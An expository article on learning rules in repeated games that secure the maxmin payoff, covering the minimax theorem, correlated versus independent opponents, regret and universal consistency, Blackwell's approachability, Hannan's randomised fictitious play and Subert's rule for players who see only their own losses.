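# Learning rules that guarantee the maxmin payoff in repeated games

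## The maxmin payoff and what it means to guarantee it

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice again and again. In every round, each player picks an action and gets a payoff that depends on what everyone picked. A learning rule is a method for choosing a player's next action, or the probabilities with which to draw it, based on what the player has seen so far. Game theorists, statisticians and computer scientists have studied such rules since the 1950s, and safety is one of the oldest standards for judging them. The maxmin payoff of a game is the most that a player can be sure of getting on average, whatever the others do. A rule is safe if its long-run average payoff is at least that much, or falls short by no more than a small chosen amount, against every opponent, including one who knows the rule and wants to do harm. Against friendly or careless opponents, a player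 can often do far better than the maxmin payoff.

### The stage game and its maxmin payoff

The stage game is the one-round game that the players repeat. It has finitely many players, each with finitely many actions. The guarantee concerns one player, called the learner. The learner's action is a, the combination of actions that all the others choose is b, and the learner's payoff is u(a, b). A pure strategy is a single action. A mixed strategy p is a probability distribution from which the learner draws its action. The expected payoff of p against b is u(p, b), the sum of p(a) × u(a, b) over all actions a.

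Suppose the learner settles on p and the others then make the moves that hurt most. The learner expects the smallest of the numbers u(p, b). The maxmin payoff v is the best that any choice of p can make of this worst case:

v = max over p of ( min over b of u(p, b) )

A p that attains the maximum is a maxmin strategy. Letting the opponents randomise too does not change v, since an average of payoffs is never below the lowest of them. If the learner cannot randomise, replacing p with single actions a in the formula gives the pure maxmin payoff, which is never higher than v and often lower.

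Matching pennies illustrates the difference. The learner and one opponent each show heads or tails, and the learner receives 1 if the coins match and 0 otherwise.

| | Opponent: heads | Opponent: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Learner: heads | 1 | 0 |
| Learner: tails | 0 | 1 |

Either action can earn 0, so the pure maxmin payoff is 0. If the learner shows heads with probability p, its expected payoff is p against heads and 1 − p against tails. The smaller of these is largest at p = 1/2, so v = 1/2.

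In larger games, we can use linear programming to find the p and the largest number w such that u(p, b) ≥ w for every b. *Mastering multi-player games* (Azar, Feige and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which the learner has four actions and faces four possible combinations of opposing moves. Action 1 pays 2 against combination 1, each other action pays 1 against the combination with its own number, and every other pairing pays 0. Playing action 1 with probability 1/7 and each of the others with probability 2/7 earns an expected payoff of exactly 2/7 against every combination, which equals v.

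The calculation uses only the learner's own payoffs. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, list this as an advantage of maxmin play and add that if a player has several maxmin strategies, any of them guarantees the maxmin payoff. Playing a strategy from a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone) does not guarantee this payoff. If a game has several equilibria and the players aim at different ones, they can all end up below their maxmin payoffs.

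### One opponent: the minimax theorem

Now reverse the order. A single opponent commits to a mixed strategy q, the learner finds out what q is, and the learner replies with its best action. The lowest payoff to which the opponent can hold the learner in this way is the minmax payoff, the minimum over q of the maximum over a of u(a, q). It cannot be below v, because a learner who knows q can always ignore the knowledge and play a maxmin strategy. Could it be higher? John von Neumann proved in 1928 that with one opponent it is not:

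max over p of ( min over q of u(p, q) ) = min over q of ( max over p of u(p, q) )

This is the minimax theorem, and it depends on randomising. In matching pennies without mixed strategies, a learner who must show its coin first can secure 0, and one who sees the other coin first gets 1. With mixed strategies, both payoffs become 1/2, because an opponent who tosses a fair coin gives the learner an expected payoff of 1/2 whatever it does.

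Textbooks usually state the theorem for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. But the equation contains only the learner's payoffs, so it holds for the learner in any two-player game, whatever the opponent wants. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) uses losses instead of payoffs throughout, which swaps the maxima and minima. Its proof of the hard half uses a repeated game in which one side follows a learning rule and the other always makes the most damaging reply. The averages of the two sides' play give the two strategies that the theorem needs.

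### Two opponents: why the equality fails

With more than one opponent, the usual definition of the minmax payoff restricts the opponents to randomising independently of one another. Gossner and Hörner (2006) also use this definition in *When is the individually rational payoff in a repeated game*. For example, a learner might pick L or R against two opponents who each pick H or T.

| Opponents' moves | Learner: L | Learner: R |
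|---|---|---|
| H, H | 0 | 1 |
| H, T | 1 | 1 |
| T, H | 1 | 1 |
| T, T | 1 | 0 |

*Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* (Bavly and Peretz, 2019) studies this game with every payoff lowered by 1. Gossner and Hörner describe the game as two lovers trying to meet at a bridge or a cottage while a chaperone, who can watch only one of the two places, tries to stop them.

A learner who plays L with probability p expects 1 − p against (H, H), p against (T, T) and 1 otherwise, so v = 1/2. Suppose the opponents play H with independent probabilities x and y, which the learner knows. Then L fails with probability xy and R with probability (1 − x)(1 − y). The product of these probabilities is x(1 − x) × y(1 − y), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller one is at most 1/4. The learner picks the action less likely to fail and expects at least 3/4. When x = y = 1/2, it expects exactly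 3/4, so the minmax payoff is 3/4.

If the opponents can share one coin, both playing H when it lands heads and T when it lands tails, each action fails half the time and the learner's payoff falls to 1/2. This equals v because a group that can coordinate perfectly is in effect a single opponent whose actions are the combinations b, so the minimax theorem applies, as Azar and colleagues point out. The theorem does not hold in general for opponents who cannot coordinate, as the lecture notes *Computational Game Solving* (2021) also state. Independent opponents can play (H, H) or (T, T), but they cannot produce the mixture that plays each half the time. Coordinated opponents can also hold the learner to a lower payoff than independent ones in the four-action game above, when its four combinations are the joint moves of two opponents with two actions each. Azar and colleagues show that independent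 opponents cannot hold the learner down to 2/7, and working through the case gives 1/3 as the lowest payoff they can force.

In the L-or-R game, a learner can be sure of only 1/2, even if the opponents have no shared coin, because the 3/4 assumes that the learner knows x and y. Suppose the opponents know the learner's rule and can see the history of play. They both play H whenever the rule gives L a probability of at least 1/2, and both play T otherwise. Their choices are formally independent because neither opponent randomises, but they coordinate perfectly, and the learner's expected payoff is never more than 1/2 in any round. The same approach works against any rule in any game. The opponents compute the learner's current mixed strategy p and choose the b that minimises u(p, b). By the definition of v, this minimum is at most v, so no learning rule can guarantee more than v.

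Independent opponents can also acquire a secret source of shared randomness during play. In one of Gossner and Hörner's examples, the lovers know where each of them went, while the chaperone learns only whether they chose the same place. In odd rounds the lovers choose at random. If they match, they return to the same place in the next round, and the chaperone knows that they will be together but not where. Their chance of success in an even round is 1/2 after a match and 1/4 otherwise. Each case occurs half of the time, so the average is 3/8, compared with 1/4 without the trick. Opponents can exploit a learner who sees only its own payoffs in the same way. Bavly and Peretz explain that this cannot happen if everyone sees and remembers everything, because the opponents' next moves are then independent from the learner's point of view, given the full history.

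The distinction matters for the best-known use of these quantities, the folk theorems, which describe the average payoffs that can arise in equilibrium when patient players repeat a game. No player accepts less in equilibrium than it could get by deviating, so the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player is a floor. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, call this part obvious. The converse is surprising, since it says that essentially every feasible combination of payoffs above the floors is an equilibrium outcome. Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games*, gives a version for payoffs strictly above the floors when the set of feasible payoffs has full dimension. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, let the punishing players randomise, which lowers the floor. In matching pennies,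 a player who anticipates the punishment can get 1 if the punisher is restricted to pure strategies, but a punisher who mixes can hold that player to 1/2.

With two players, each gets at least v in any equilibrium of the repeated game. With more players, if opponents are independent and everyone sees past moves, each gets at least the minmax payoff. The L-or-R player therefore gets at least 3/4 in equilibrium, but a learner can be sure of only 1/2, because an equilibrium player knows the others' strategies and a learner does not. The terminology is confusing. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013), for instance, uses "minimax value" for v, the payoff under correlated punishment. Azar and colleagues note that computing v takes polynomial time, while computing the minmax payoff against independent opponents is NP-hard with three or more players.

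### Repeated play

In round t, the learner chooses a mixed strategy p_t based on what it has observed, draws an action from it, and receives a payoff. The opponents choose simultaneously. A history is the record of all moves so far. In the standard formalism of *Repeated Games with Complete Information*, a pure strategy for the repeated game assigns an action to every history.

A learner is judged by its average payoff over the first T rounds as T grows. This average may not converge. If the payoffs are 0 for one round, 1 for the next two, 0 for the next four and so on in blocks of doubling length, the average keeps moving between about 1/3 and 2/3. The usual measure is therefore the lower limit of the averages, which is 1/3 in this example. It is the highest level that the average eventually never falls below by more than an arbitrarily small amount.

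Since the learner randomises, a guarantee must be stated in probabilistic terms, commonly in one of three ways. A rule secures v in expectation if the lower limit of its expected average payoff is at least v. It secures v in probability if, for every ε > 0, the probability that the average payoff after T rounds is below v − ε tends to zero as T grows. It secures v almost surely if, with probability 1, the lower limit of the average payoff is at least v. With bounded payoffs, an almost sure guarantee implies one in probability, which implies one in expectation.

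The reverse implications fail, as two examples in matching pennies show. In the first, the learner tosses a coin once, before the first round, and shows that side forever. Against an opponent who always shows heads, it expects exactly 1/2 in every round, but its actual average is either 1 or 0, so the guarantee holds only in expectation. In the second, the learner normally mixes evenly, but at round 2^k it decides, with probability 1/k, to show heads until round 2^(k+1). If the opponent always shows tails, each such stretch lowers the average to about 1/4 or less. These stretches become ever less likely, so the guarantee holds in probability. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … diverges, so with probability 1 there are infinitely many of them, and the guarantee does not hold almost surely.

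What a learner can do depends heavily on what it observes. Under full feedback, it learns after each round what payoff each of its actions would have earned against the opponents' moves in that round. Under own-payoff feedback, also called bandit feedback, it learns only the payoff it received. In the L-or-R game, a learner who played L and received 1 cannot tell from this whether R would have given 1 or 0. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi use the term "unknown game" for the case in which a player observes only its own loss.

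What a learner can guarantee also depends on the type of opponent. An oblivious opponent fixes all its moves in advance, which is a reasonable model of the weather. A reactive opponent, such as a human rival or a stock market, can base each move on everything that happened before. The learner who tosses its coin only once has an expected payoff of 1/2 per round against any oblivious opponent, but a reactive opponent can keep it from earning anything after the first round.

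A guarantee against oblivious opponents can fail against reactive ones when the learner's strategy depends on its own past draws. Suppose instead that a rule computes p_t from the opponents' past moves alone. An oblivious opponent could have fixed in advance any sequence of moves that a reactive opponent makes, and the rule would have chosen the same mixed strategies against it. A bound on expected payoffs that holds for every fixed sequence therefore also holds against reactive opponents. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove a lemma of this kind for regret, which compares the learner's total payoff with that of its best single action in hindsight, and the same argument works when the comparison is with v. It doesn't apply to the single coin toss, because from round 2 on the learner's strategy depends on its own first draw. It generally doesn't apply under own-payoff feedback either, because what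 the learner sees depends on what it drew.

Even the most hostile opponent may know the learner's rule, the history and the current probabilities p_t, but it does not know the outcome of the current random draw. Without this restriction, randomising would be useless, because an opponent who saw the learner's coin before showing its own would win every round of matching pennies. A deterministic learner gives its opponent the same advantage, since anyone who knows the rule can work out its next action. For every deterministic rule, there is even a fixed sequence of heads and tails that makes it lose every round.

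### The player who knows the game

A player who knows u can easily secure v by computing a maxmin strategy once and drawing from it afresh in every round, ignoring everything it sees. Given any history, the opponents' next move b is independent of the learner's fresh draw, so the learner's expected payoff in that round is at least v. Opponents who react can make the payoffs of different rounds depend on one another, so the ordinary law of large numbers does not show that the average of the actual payoffs is also at least v in the long run. But the difference between each payoff and its expected value given the past has mean zero whatever the past was. These differences therefore form a martingale difference sequence, and when they are bounded, the strong law for martingales makes their average tend to zero almost surely. The average payoff then has a lower limit of at least v, almost surely,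 against every opponent, including those who react.

The guarantee also has a convergence rate. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the learner's actual total over T rounds falls short of its expected total by more than √((T/2) ln(1/δ)) with probability at most δ. This follows from the Hoeffding–Azuma inequality, which Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi use to get from expected to actual totals. In 10,000 rounds of matching pennies with δ = 1%, this bound is about 152, so the learner collects at least 4,848 with probability 99%. Over a million rounds, its average payoff is at least 0.498 with the same probability.

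So a player who knows the game can guarantee the maxmin payoff without learning. Hargreaves Heap and Seven stress that a maxmin player's actual payoff can differ from the guarantee, because it depends on what the other player does, and they give examples of games in which two maxmin players both do better than in any Nash equilibrium. But a maxmin player can also earn much less than the opponent's play allows. In matching pennies, an even mix earns an average of 1/2 per round against everybody, even an opponent who always shows heads, from whom a player who noticed would earn 1 per round. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, show the same problem in symmetric zero-sum games, where v is 0. A player who sticks to the equilibrium strategy never loses in expectation but may never win either, however badly the opponent plays. Rules that keep regret low risk losing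 an amount of the order of √T over T rounds, but can win an amount proportional to T from a weak opponent. Over 10,000 rounds, that means risking hundreds for a possible gain of thousands.

A player who does not know u cannot compute a maxmin strategy. Mixing evenly over all actions happens to be a maxmin strategy in matching pennies, but in the four-action game it guarantees only 1/4 instead of 2/7. If we add 96 actions whose payoff is always 0, v stays at 2/7 but the even mix guarantees only 1/100. A player who does not know u has to learn from play which actions are worth using, against opponents who may be trying to make the evidence misleading.

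## 1956 to 1957: Blackwell and Hannan show that regret can be made to vanish

### Fictitious play and its weakness

A simple way to learn from past play is to count how often the opponents have made each move and choose the action that does best against those frequencies. George Brown of the RAND Corporation proposed this rule, called fictitious play, in 1951. The name comes from his picture of a player who runs through the game in imagination. That same year, Julia Robinson proved that if both players in a two-player zero-sum game follow the rule, the frequencies of their actions approach a Nash equilibrium and the average payoff approaches v. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi report that the result extends to two-player games in which each player has two actions, but not to all two-player games. Lloyd Shapley found one in which the frequencies never settle.

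Robinson's theorem covers only opponents who also follow the rule. Against other opponents, the learner can do much worse. In matching pennies, for example, the learner might show heads whenever the opponent's past heads and tails are level. An opponent who works this out can show tails in round 1. Tails then leads, so the learner shows tails in round 2, and the opponent shows heads. The counts are level again, and the cycle repeats. The learner earns 0 in every round, although v is 1/2 and the better of the two fixed actions averages at least 1/2 per round. The opponent can do this without watching the learner, just by alternating between tails and heads.

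Tossing a coin to break ties only partly fixes the problem. Li (2008), in *Strategies in Repeated Games*, shows that in matching pennies this version of fictitious play has an expected total below the better fixed action's total by 1/2 for every round that leaves the opponent's heads and tails level, plus another 1/2 if they are not level at the end. Against an opponent who always shows heads, the learner therefore falls only half a point short in total. Against an opponent who alternates, the counts are level after every second round, and the learner's average falls to 1/4.

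The same attack works against any deterministic rule, so no such rule can guarantee more than the pure maxmin payoff, which is 0 in matching pennies. Li credits Thomas Cover with first documenting this weakness for matching pennies, in 1967. A rule that works in all games must randomise in at least some situations, as Fudenberg and Levine (1995) stress in *Conditional Universal Consistency*. It need not randomise in a game where one action is always best.

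### Regret and universal consistency

The comparison with the better fixed action leads to a general standard. If the learner plays a_1, …, a_T and the opponents play b_1, …, b_T, the learner's regret after T rounds is

R_T = max over a of ( u(a, b_1) + … + u(a, b_T) ) − ( u(a_1, b_1) + … + u(a_T, b_T) )

Regret is what the best single action would have earned against the opponents' actual moves, minus what the learner earned. If the opponent shows heads in 7 of 10 rounds of matching pennies and the learner matches 5 times, the regret is 7 − 5 = 2. Regret can also be negative. A learner who notices that the opponent is alternating and matches every time earns T over T rounds, while each fixed action earns about T/2.

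A rule is universally consistent if, against every opponent, the upper limit of its average regret R_T/T is almost surely at most 0. Fudenberg and Levine use this name, while Hart and Mas-Colell (1999), in *A General Class of Adaptive Strategies*, call the same property Hannan consistency. They describe it as the learner earning, in the long run, at least as much as it would from its best reply to the overall frequencies of the others' moves.

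A more ambitious benchmark would be the payoff of a player who foresees every move, which is T in matching pennies. No rule can come close to this against an opponent who tosses a fair coin, because every rule then earns T/2 on average. Even the benchmark of the best single action can't be met exactly against this opponent. The side that comes up more often appears about T/2 + 0.4√T times on average, so every rule has an expected regret of about 0.4√T, or about 40 in 10,000 rounds. Total regret must therefore be allowed to grow with √T, even though average regret can vanish.

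The standard is weak in other respects. Fudenberg and Levine point out that against an opponent who alternates between heads and tails, it requires only an average of 1/2, although the pattern is obvious. It also takes the opponents' moves as given. A reactive opponent might have moved differently if the learner had played one action throughout, so the benchmark may differ from what that action would have earned.

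### Blackwell's approachability theorem

David Blackwell (1956) studied a more general problem in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*. In each round, the learner receives a vector of numbers g(a, b), such as amounts of different goods, instead of a single number. The learner wants the average of these vectors to end up in some target set S. Blackwell called S approachable if the learner has a rule that makes the distance between the average vector and S tend to 0, almost surely, whatever the opponent does.

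With ordinary payoffs, the learner can push its average towards the set of numbers that are at least c if, and only if, c ≤ v. Half-spaces are almost as easy. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, such as a straight line in the plane. It is approachable exactly when the learner has a mixed strategy whose expected vector payoff lies in the half-space against every b. To check this, one can measure payoffs at right angles to the boundary, which turns the vectors into single numbers. Blackwell's theorem extends the result to other sets:

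A closed convex set S is approachable if and only if every half-space that contains S is approachable.

The condition must hold for every half-space that contains the target, not just the ones that define it. Suppose that one action always gives the payoff (1, 0) and the other always gives (0, 1), and that the learner wants both averages to be at least 1. The learner can approach either of the two half-spaces that define this target by always playing the corresponding action. But the two averages always add up to 1, so the learner cannot approach the half-space of points whose coordinates add up to at least 2, which also contains the target.

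One direction of the theorem is immediate, since a learner who approaches S also approaches every half-space that contains S. For the other direction, Blackwell gave an explicit rule. Let A be the average vector so far.

1. If A is in S, play anything.
2. Otherwise, find the point y of S that is closest to A.
3. Draw the flat boundary through y at right angles to the line from A to y. All of S lies on the far side of it from A.
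4. Play a mixed strategy that keeps the expected vector payoff on the same side as S, whatever the opponent does.

The learner may need a different mixed strategy in each round because the direction from A to S changes. None of these strategies has to keep the payoff in S on its own.

To see why the rule works, let A_t be the average after t rounds, d_t its distance from S, and y the point of S closest to A_(t−1). Let g_t be the vector payoff in round t. Then t(A_t − y) equals (t − 1)(A_(t−1) − y) plus g_t − y. The distance d_t is at most the distance from A_t to y, so squaring gives

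t² d_t² ≤ (t − 1)² d_(t−1)² + 2(t − 1) (A_(t−1) − y) · (g_t − y) + |g_t − y|²

where the dot stands for the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Step 4 ensures that the expected value of the middle term, given the past, is at most 0. If all payoffs and S lie within distance 1 of the origin, the last term is at most 4. The expected value of t² d_t² therefore grows by at most 4 per round. After T rounds it is at most 4T, and dividing by T² gives

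expected value of d_T² ≤ 4/T

The expected distance is then at most 2/√T, a rate that also appears in a Columbia University lecture note. After 10,000 rounds, it is at most 0.02. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi complete the proof of almost sure convergence with the same kind of martingale argument that works for a player who knows the game and repeats a maxmin strategy.

### Regret as a vector

To apply the theorem to regret, we define a vector payoff with one coordinate for each of the learner's N actions. In a round where the learner plays a and the opponents play b, coordinate k is u(k, b) − u(a, b), which is how much more the learner would have earned by playing k. The average of these vectors lists the average regret for each action. Universal consistency means that this average approaches the set of vectors with no positive coordinate.

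Blackwell's rule is simple in this case. Changing every positive regret to 0 and leaving the others alone gives the closest point of the target set, so the direction from that point to the current average consists of only the positive regrets. If the learner plays each action with probability proportional to its positive regret, the expected value of the middle term in the proof is exactly 0 against every b. Hart and Mas-Colell later studied this rule under the name regret matching.

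Suppose that in matching pennies the total regret is 30 for heads and 10 for tails. The learner shows heads with probability 3/4. If the opponent shows heads, the regret for heads rises by 1/4 on average, because the learner fails to match with probability 1/4, and the regret for tails falls by 3/4. Weighting these changes by the current regrets gives 30 × 1/4 − 10 × 3/4 = 0. If the opponent shows tails, both changes have the opposite sign and the weighted sum is again 0. The opponent can therefore raise one regret only by lowering the other enough to compensate.

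With N actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, each round adds at most N − 1 to the expected sum of the squared positive total regrets, since the regret for the action played doesn't change and each other regret changes by at most 1. The expected regret after T rounds is therefore at most √((N − 1)T). In 10,000 rounds of matching pennies, where N is 2, this bound is 100, or 0.01 per round. The bound also applies against opponents who react to past play, because the argument for each round holds for any past and any next move.

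### Hannan's random noise

James Hannan, a statistician at Michigan State University, reached the same goal with a different method in *Approximation to Bayes Risk in Repeated Play* (1957). His method adds random noise to fictitious play. In each round, the learner takes the total that each action would have earned so far, adds a new random number to each total, and plays the action with the highest sum.

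Hannan compared ordinary fictitious play with an imaginary rule that also counts the opponents' present move, before they have made it. According to Li's summary, Hannan proved that fictitious play never earns more in total than the best single action, and that the imaginary rule never earns less. In matching pennies against an opponent who alternates, with coin tosses to break ties, the average payoffs are 1/4 for fictitious play, 1/2 for either fixed action and 3/4 for the imaginary rule.

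The second fact follows by induction. Suppose the imaginary rule has so far earned at least as much as any single action. In the next round, it plays the action a that will have the highest total after that round. The rule had earned at least as much as a before the round and earns the same as a during it, so its total is still at least as high as a's. Since a now has the highest total of any action, the rule has earned at least as much as every action.

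No real player can follow the imaginary rule, but noise makes the real rule behave almost like it. Let the random numbers be uniform between 0 and some size D, and let payoffs again lie between 0 and 1. A single round changes each total by at most 1, which is small compared with noise of size D. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, using an analysis by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, show that knowing the present move is then worth at most N/D per round in expectation. The noise itself costs the imaginary rule at most D over the whole game, because it can favour a wrong action by no more than that. Adding the two costs gives

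expected regret ≤ D + NT/D

More noise makes the learner harder to predict but slower to use what it has seen. The bound is lowest at D = √(NT), where it equals 2√(NT). In 10,000 rounds of matching pennies, D is about 141 and the bound is about 283, or 0.028 per round. Against the alternating opponent, the totals never differ by more than 1, so the learner shows each side with probability between 0.49 and 0.51, and its expected regret is about 35, far below the bound. Against an opponent who always shows heads, the lead of heads exceeds 141 after 142 rounds, and from then on the noise no longer affects the learner's choices.

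The choice D = √(NT) requires knowing T in advance. A learner who doesn't know T can set D = √(Nt) in round t, so that the noise grows over time. This raises the bound to 2√(2NT) and makes the rule universally consistent. Hannan's own bounds have the same order. Gilliland's *Approximation to Bayes Risk in Sequences of Non-Finite Decision Problems* gives the order of the average regret as 1/√T, uniformly over all sequences of opposing moves. Other kinds of noise make the bound depend less on the number of actions, N. With exponentially distributed noise, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi obtain a bound of order √(T ln N), which is an improvement when N is large.

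The fresh noise in each round protects the learner from reactive opponents. Against a fixed sequence of moves, a learner who drew the noise once and kept it would have the same expected payoff. But a reactive opponent could gradually infer that noise from the learner's actions and then predict every move, because the rule is deterministic once the noise is known. With fresh noise, the learner's probabilities depend only on the opponents' past moves, so the bound on expected regret against oblivious opponents also holds against reactive ones.

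### From vanishing regret to the maxmin payoff

Every universally consistent rule secures v, including Blackwell's and Hannan's, even though neither of these computes a maxmin strategy. To prove this, let q_T(b) be the fraction of the first T rounds in which the opponents played the combination b, and let u(a, q_T) be the average of u(a, b) weighted by these fractions.

By the definition of regret, the learner's average payoff equals

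max over a of ( u(a, b_1) + … + u(a, b_T) ) / T − R_T/T

Grouping the rounds by the opponents' moves turns this into

max over a of u(a, q_T) − R_T/T

Now let p be a maxmin strategy. The learner does not need to know it. The payoff u(p, q_T) is an average of the payoffs u(a, q_T) over the actions a, so the largest of them is at least as high:

max over a of u(a, q_T) ≥ u(p, q_T)

By the definition of a maxmin strategy, u(p, b) ≥ v for every b, so the same is true of the average over b:

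u(p, q_T) ≥ v

Putting the lines together,

average payoff ≥ v − R_T/T

If a player is universally consistent, then almost surely the upper limit of the last term is at most 0, so the lower limit of the average payoff is at least v against every opponent. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove this for two-player zero-sum games, and also show that the average payoff converges to v if both players are universally consistent. Robinson's theorem gives the same conclusion when both players use fictitious play, but it gives neither player a guarantee if the other does something else.

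The learner often earns more than v, because it earns nearly as much as its best reply to q_T. Suppose the opponents play each combination a quarter of the time in the game with four actions and four opposing combinations, where v = 2/7. Action 1 then pays 1/2 on average and the others 1/4, so a universally consistent learner averages at least 1/2 in the long run. The opponents can hold the learner to 2/7 only by playing combination 1 in 1/7 of the rounds and each of the others in 2/7.

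With several opponents, q_T describes their joint moves, which may be correlated even if they never share a coin. In the L-or-R game, the two opponents can both play H in odd rounds and both play T in even rounds. Each plays H half the time, but q_T puts half its weight on (H, H) and half on (T, T), so L and R each give an average payoff of 1/2. Vanishing regret therefore guarantees v, not the minmax payoff of 3/4. If the opponents toss separate fair coins in every round, q_T approaches the independent mixture and the learner gets 3/4.

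A rule can be safe without having vanishing regret. The even mix in matching pennies is safe, but its regret against an opponent who always shows heads grows like T/2. The table below gives approximate expected totals for 10,000 rounds, assuming that fictitious play shows heads when the counts are tied and that Blackwell's learner mixes evenly when it has no positive regret.

| Rule | Opponent always shows heads | Opponent alternates tails and heads | Guaranteed against every opponent |
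|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Even mix | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Blackwell's rule | 9,999 | 4,940 | 4,900 |
| Hannan's rule, D = 141 | 9,976 | 4,965 | 4,717 |

Blackwell's and Hannan's rules earn more against a careless opponent than a fixed maxmin strategy does, and they also need less information. Both use only the payoffs that each action would have earned in past rounds, so a player with full feedback can follow them without seeing the payoff table in advance.

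### A result that few people noticed

Hannan was a meteorologist in the US Army during the Second World War. In Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010), *A Conversation with James Hannan*, he recalls forecasting the weather in China by searching the records for days with similar conditions and predicting what had typically followed. His work on games grew out of his doctorate under Herbert Robbins on compound decision problems, in which a statistician pools information from many decisions of the same kind.

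The two discoveries overlapped in time. Blackwell's paper on vector payoffs reached the journal in September 1954. He applied approachability to regret in a short companion paper, *Controlled random walks*. The bibliography at Celebratio Mathematica, an online archive about mathematicians, lists that paper under a congress held in Amsterdam the same month and gives 1956 as its year of publication. Hannan did not at first see that approachability was relevant, and he remembered Blackwell making the connection only after Hannan's own work was complete. He had also heard, from someone whose name he had forgotten, that Blackwell acknowledged Hannan had been first. Hannan was recalling this more than fifty years later, and the printed dates alone do not settle who was first. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi credit both men.

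Blackwell suggested publishing Hannan's results in a Princeton series on game theory. Hannan spent 1956–57 on leave at Stanford, where Albert Bowker and Samuel Karlin took an interest in his work because of the connection with Blackwell. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi write that, early on, only Hannan's students and a few others knew the details, and they suggest that the paper's "cryptic writing style and notation" may be why.

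Researchers in other fields later rediscovered parts of Hannan's result. Li lists work by Cover in 1967, by Meir Feder, Neri Merhav and Michael Gutman in 1992, by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra in 1993, and by Thomas Chung in 1994, among others, as containing results that are in Hannan's paper or follow directly from it. Li wrote this at Hannan's university under one of Hannan's former students, so the account is not neutral. But Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi describe a similar pattern across the whole subject. Statisticians, game theorists, information theorists and computer scientists independently discovered many of the same principles, and their different vocabularies made the overlap hard to notice.

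Hannan's work gained recognition in the 1990s, when computer scientists studying how to learn from data that arrive one item at a time rediscovered it. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi think the term "Hannan consistency" may have first appeared in the 2001 published version of Hart and Mas-Colell's paper. In 2006, the *New York Times* used Hannan as an example in an article about scientists who rediscover what others have found.

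## 1967 to 1980: players who do not know the game

Blackwell and Hannan assumed that the player knows the payoff table and sees the opponents' moves after every round. Their rules require the payoff that every action would have earned in each round, but a player who sees only its own payoff learns only the payoff of the action it took.

*Repetitive Play of an Unknown Game Against Nature* (1967), the Stanford dissertation of Bruno Subert (also spelled Shubert), dropped both assumptions. The player starts out knowing only its own finite set of actions. It doesn't know the opponent's possible moves, which may be infinite in number, or the payoff from any combination of moves. After each round it learns only its own result, which may depend partly on luck. As far as Subert knew, all earlier work had given the player the payoff table and at least a random estimate of how often the opponent made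 each move.

Subert counts losses instead of payoffs. A loss of 1 is a payoff of −1, so the player wants a low average loss. The maxmin payoff v corresponds to the value of the game, V = −v, which is the lowest expected loss that a mixed strategy can guarantee against every opposing move.

### Two games that a player cannot tell apart

The following example from Subert's report shows how little information the player has. The player has two actions, A and B, and the opponent has two moves. An X means that a coin toss decides whether the player loses 1 or nothing, so the expected loss is 1/2.

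| Opponent's move | Game 1: A | Game 1: B | Game 2: A | Game 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | X | X | 0 |
| Second | X | 0 | X | 0 |

In game 2, the player should always play B. In game 1, the better action depends on how often the opponent makes each move. If the opponent makes the first move in 30% of rounds, A loses 0.35 per round on average and B loses 0.15. The player doesn't know which game it is in and may never find out, because if the opponent in game 1 always makes its second move, A and B produce the same losses as in game 2.

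Subert's rule works without identifying the game. Its average loss approaches that of the best single action against the opponent's actual moves, the benchmark used to define regret. That action's average loss is 0.15 in the example from game 1 and 0 in game 2. The rule requires an oblivious opponent, which Subert calls Nature.

### Test plays and active plays

The rule keeps a running record for each of the player's m actions. In round n, it works as follows.

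1. Toss a coin that lands heads with probability p_n. These probabilities fall to zero, but slowly enough that n × p_n grows without limit.
2. If the coin lands heads, the round is a test play. Choose one of the m actions with equal probability, observe the loss, and add (1 + loss) × m/p_n to the record of that action.
3. If it lands tails, the round is an active play. Choose the action with the smallest record, and leave all the records unchanged.

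The factor m/p_n corrects for the rarity of tests. In round n, the rule tests any given action with probability p_n/m, so the expected addition to its record is 1 plus the action's expected loss in that round. With two actions and p_n = 1/n^(1/3), a test in round 1,000 counts for 20 rounds and a test in round 8,000 counts for 40. The added 1 raises every record equally on average, so it doesn't favour any action. The player therefore follows a version of fictitious play, using estimates of the totals that a player with full feedback would know.

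Subert's rule avoids the weakness of fictitious play against alternating moves because its records are noisy. The proof resembles Hannan's. It compares the real player with an imaginary one who chooses the action with the smallest record after the current round's result is added. By Hannan's induction argument, the imaginary player's estimated total loss is never higher than that of any single action. The records don't change in active rounds, so the two players can choose differently only in test rounds, whose share of all rounds tends to zero.

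The imaginary player's estimated loss might still be lower than its true loss, because it sees the latest test result before choosing and so favours actions that happened to do well in that test. This matters only when a single test can change which action leads. One test moves a record by an amount of order 1/p_n, while the noise accumulated in the records is of order √(n/p_n), about √(n × p_n) times larger. For example, if there are two actions, all losses are zero and p_n = 1/n^(1/3), then in round 1,000,000 a test moves a record by 200, but the difference between the two records has a standard deviation of about 17,000. Subert uses a version of the central limit theorem with explicit error bounds to show that, whatever sequence Nature has chosen, the two records are rarely close enough for one test to change which action leads. The added 1 in step 2 ensures there is noise even when the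 losses are zero.

The theorem states that if expected losses are nonnegative and the third moments of the losses have a common bound, then the difference between the average loss and the benchmark tends to zero in probability, uniformly over Nature's sequences. For any margin and probability of failure, the same number of rounds is enough for every sequence. Since the benchmark never exceeds V, the rule also secures V in probability against every oblivious opponent.

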